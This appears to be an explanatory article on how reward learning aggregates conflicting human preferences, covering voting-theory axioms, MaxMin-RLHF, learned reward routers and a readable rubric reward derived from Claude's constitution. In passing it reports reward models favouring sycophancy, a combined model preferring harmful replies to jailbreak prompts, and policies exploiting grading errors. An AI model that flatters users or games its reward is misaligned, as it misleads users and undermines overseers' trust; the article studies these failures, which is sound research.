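Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, tested reward training against two conditions from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires the model to score one response above another if every voter prefers it. Pairwise majority consistency requires the model to produce the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the model can represent it. Ge and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training can fail both conditions when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features,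 as it is when a developer trains only a new output layer on a frozen language model.

Their proof starts with three responses that have two features each: a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0). Suppose three quarters of voters weight the features (1, 1), so they prefer a to b and b to c. The rest use weights of (−1, 0) and have the opposite order. The best single fit spaces the three scores evenly, and with these features it can do so only by giving the second feature no weight. Now add c′ = (−0.001, 0.0019), a near copy of c. Both groups prefer c′ to c, by 0.0009 and 0.001, but the fitted model counts only the first feature and scores c′ lower. (The proof also adds near copies of a and b, which keep the fit almost where it was.)

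In this example, the model makes its mistake on a difference that voters would hardly notice. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and don't aim to outperform existing training methods, but they offer a rule that meets both conditions. It fills the ranking from the top, choosing for each place the response with the most head-to-head wins among those the features allow there, and it never reverses a unanimous preference. In October 2026, *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* gave a linear-programming method that meets these conditions and also guarantees first place to any response that beats every other head to head.

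*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that Xiao and colleagues showed in 2025 that ordinary RLHF does satisfy the majority conditions if a single person labels each comparison. Many datasets are built this way, so the failure may be less common than the original theorem suggests. But following the majority is itself a choice of values, since a model can meet both of Ge and colleagues' conditions and still never give a large minority the answer they want.

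Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss in average benefit. They assume that each person's benefit from a response lies between 0 and 1, and that someone who sees a gap of d between two responses picks the better one with probability σ(ηd). If η is 10 and the gap is 0.3, they pick it 95% of the time. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the average benefit the trained policy delivers. For ordinary RLHF without the KL penalty, distortion grows at least in proportion to η and at most in proportion to η². With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee distortion below about η/2 when η is large, and NLHF achieves this bound. Losses on ordinary data may be much smaller.

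### Protecting the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses the best-worst-score rule with groups of people as the voters. It sorts users into groups by repeatedly assigning each user to the reward model that best predicts their labels and then retraining each model on its own users. At every training step, the policy learns from the group it currently serves worst.

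In the test, GPT-4 simulated two groups of users with different preferences. The first two results columns show how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices. The last two show how often a judge applying each group's preferences favoured the trained policy over the starting model.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy, majority (%) | Accuracy, minority (%) | Wins, majority (%) | Wins, minority (%) |
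|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 52.0 |
| 2:1 | 72.8 | 48.8 | 57.8 | 44.0 |
| 6:1 | 72.4 | 45.2 | 54.8 | 48.0 |
| 10:1 | 71.6 | 42.0 | 55.1 | 45.1 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 57.5 | 60.0 |

Once the majority was twice the size of the minority, training on a single reward model left the minority worse off than no training. MaxMin-RLHF helped both groups. The win rates come from only 50 prompts, so gaps of a few points could be chance, but two other pairs of groups showed a similar pattern.

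Because the rule takes a minimum, it depends on a common zero point, which Bradley–Terry scores lack. It also ignores group size, so 1% of users can count as much as the other 99%.

A policy can also mix its answers. If it gives A 20% of the time, B 36% and C 44%, it averages about 0.62 on all three scores, better than C's worst score of 0.5. *MPO* (2025) shows how this rule relates to a weighted sum that uses the weights least favourable to the policy. Here those weights are about 0.41, 0.40 and 0.18, and all three answers have the same weighted sum. So the rule also has weights, but they come from the scores and nobody sets them.

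*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes protecting groups by representing them in proportion to their size. NLHF's guarantee covers only the population as a whole, and *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines whether a policy that gives different users different answers could extend that guarantee to groups named in advance.

### The case for choosing the rule openly

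Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should choose the rule deliberately, because training on mixed data otherwise applies one implicitly. In one of their proposals, several people rank the responses to each prompt, and the developer combines the rankings with a named voting rule before training a reward model. In another, a model learns to predict how different kinds of people would rate a response, and the developer combines the predictions for a representative sample of the people the system affects. Under both proposals, the developer can change the rule without collecting new labels.

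An open rule is easier to manipulate. Suppose three people rate a response and the system takes the average. One thinks it deserves a 3 and expects the others to give it a 6. By reporting 0, that person lowers the average from 5 to 4, closer to their own view. A median would stay at 6 either way. Conitzer and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the rule might reduce such incentives, but they compare this to relying on secrecy for computer security. The Borda count in ordinary reward training has the same weakness, and anyone who reads the research can learn about it.

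They also suggest a design close to ArmoRM's. People would justify their rankings using principles from a fixed list, and the system would learn to rate responses on each principle and combine the ratings. So they don't object to learned weights as such, but ArmoRM lacks the step in which people state how the principles apply to their choice.

### What set the priority in each system

The table compares how systems from the earlier sections would handle a disagreement like the one over A, B and C.

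| System | What sets the priority | What it was fitted to | Sees the responses? | Can people read it? | Tested on conflicts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | A tag on the prompt and a threshold | Nothing; Meta set the rule | Yes, through the safety score | The formula, but not how Meta tagged prompts | Two published examples |
| Safe-completions | Helpfulness × safety | Nothing; OpenAI chose the formula | Yes | The formula, but not the grader's reasons | Dual-use prompts, but no rival formula |
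| Meta's Love reward | One weight per reward | Nothing; Meta tried three settings | No | Yes | Overall effects only |
| Rewarded soups | One coefficient per specialist | A "user's reward" on validation prompts | No | Yes | Yes, with weaker results for opposed rewards |
| Evolutionary Soups | Gates, and a rule for picking one | Reward-model scores | Only as the model writes them | Too many coefficients to check | Yes, helpfulness against safety |
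| RACO | The user's weights, plus a correction | Nothing, apart from a constant set by trial | Through the gradients | Yes | Yes |
| ArmoRM | A gate over 19 objectives | About a million pooled preference pairs | No | The weights, but not the reasons for them | No |
| LASeR | A bandit | The policy's own DPO loss | No | Which model it picked | Averages only |
| BayesianRouter | A bandit with a learned starting point | 50,402 labelled pairs, then the DPO loss | Yes | Which model it picked | Averages only |
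| MiCRo | A router over unnamed heads | Preference pairs, then 50 examples per criterion | No | The weights; the heads need testing | Yes, on opposed criteria |
| Sparse mixture | A router over unnamed experts | Preference pairs | No | The weights; the experts need testing | Yes, by changing the weights |

For the first six systems, we can usually name who decided, such as whoever tagged the prompt for Llama 2 or set the coefficients of a rewarded soup. This is harder for the last five. Voting theorists call a rule anonymous if it treats all voters alike. ArmoRM's pooled data fails this condition because labellers who supplied more pairs have more influence. GPT-4 has by far the most, since it rated the responses behind about a third of the pairs. With LASeR, the decision can depend on which reward model happened to label similar questions first.

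### Do learned routers hide value choices?

One objection to learned routers is that the mix of pooled labels sets their priorities, usually without anyone defending that mix. Accuracy can't show whether those priorities are right, since the two gates in the painkiller example could both be 90% accurate, each on data from different labellers. Learned routers are also harder to criticize because their weights change with every prompt. Someone can object directly to fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3, but to object to a gate they must first collect its weights on many prompts and look for a pattern.

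The main argument for routers is that the same choices are harder to see in a single reward model. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which some labellers chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They trained one reward model on the helpfulness labels, one on the harmlessness labels, and one on both. They tested all three on pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

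| Training data | Prefers the harmful response (%) | Accuracy on helpfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Harmlessness labels | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Both | 25.1 | 68.2 |

When the preferences conflict, the combined model scores the harmful response higher a quarter of the time. Nobody chose that rate, and the model has no explicit weight for the trade-off that a developer could read or change. A router over the two separate models would have to make the same trade-off, but a developer could record its choice on each prompt and override it.

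A single model can at least show the problem if it outputs a range of scores for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained such models and, in one version, found that differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. In another version, judging each response by the low end of its range cut the rate of preferring harmful responses from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. But by choosing this cautious rule, the developer has again set a priority.

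Inspecting a router also can't reveal the values a policy gets from elsewhere. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained eight models that combined two base models, two feedback datasets and two training methods, with ArmoRM as the reward model. They then asked each model what a speaker would say in situations such as judging a friend's bad cake, and estimated how much weight the model gave to being informative versus being kind. The choice of base model seemed to matter more than the dataset or the method. Using ArmoRM may have reduced the differences between datasets, and the test covers only polite speech. Still, a developer could approve every weight in a gate and get a policy whose priorities come largely from its original training data.

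Both arguments have merit. The criticism is strongest against the labels and the tests, though most of it applies equally to a single reward model. The defence shows that people can inspect a router, but this does little good unless someone does. Anyone can print ArmoRM's weights, but its developers published no test on conflicts, so the choice is more unexamined than hidden. The charge of hiding choices fits LASeR better, because its records show no sign of a disagreement.

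### A reward with 89 readable weights

Developers might accept less openness if readable rewards worked worse. There is some evidence that they do, since ArmoRM was more accurate with its gate than with fixed weights, and the sparse mixture traded a little accuracy for more distinct experts.

In September 2026, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, tested a fully readable reward. They used a language model to turn the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude into 329 rubric items, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. They kept the 89 that varied enough in their experiments or that they planned to adjust. The reward is

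reward = β₁ × item 1 + β₂ × item 2 + … + β₈₉ × item 89.

The researchers had a language model read the constitution and rank several responses to each prompt. They fit the weights β to these rankings with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to full rankings. They then fine-tuned the same language model on the highest-scoring response to each training prompt. They did this separately with Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B.

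The weights are the same for every prompt, but the reward can still depend on context, because graders score an item as absent when the prompt doesn't call for it. A safety item therefore has little effect on a maths problem, even if its weight is large. This partly answers the argument for gates, which is that fixed weights can't suit every prompt.

The readable weights showed that the reward mistakenly favoured sycophancy. Gemma's fitted weight on it was positive, although the constitution discourages sycophancy and Gemma had the full text when it ranked the responses. When the researchers penalised sycophancy instead, all three models' ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it. The same happened with arguments, which were not included in the training. OpenAI, by contrast, discovered the sycophancy in GPT-4o only after release.

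The team also tested the reward on conflicts, using prompts for which people had judged the more helpful response less safe. Raising the weights on four helpfulness items made all three models more helpful but also more harmful. The readable reward let developers choose a point on this trade-off without collecting new labels, but it didn't remove the trade-off.

When the team used Gemma or Qwen, the reward ranked responses to these prompts much as leading neural reward models did. With GPT-OSS, the rank correlations were only 0.35 to 0.45, and agreement was also lower on the other tasks. Scores on 200 general-knowledge questions stayed broadly stable as the weights changed. On 200 instruction-following prompts, Gemma generally scored above its untrained baseline, while Qwen and GPT-OSS scored below theirs. So openness did not cause a large, consistent drop in performance in these tests. But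 the researchers did not compare the general quality of policies trained on the rubric with policies trained on a neural reward model, which is the comparison a developer would most want.

They also fine-tuned on responses chosen from a fixed pool. A policy that writes its own responses during training would have more chances to exploit grading errors. Even a heavy penalty on sycophancy can favour the more sycophantic of two responses if the grader misjudges them. The method also requires a lot of grading, with about 2.35 million item grades for Gemma alone.

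Being able to read the weights also doesn't tell us who should set them. Anthropic wrote the constitution, each model's reading of it produced the first weights, and the researchers then changed the ones they wanted to study. For the painkiller question, a user could see exactly how much the reward favours a frank answer, but would still need a way to get that weight changed.
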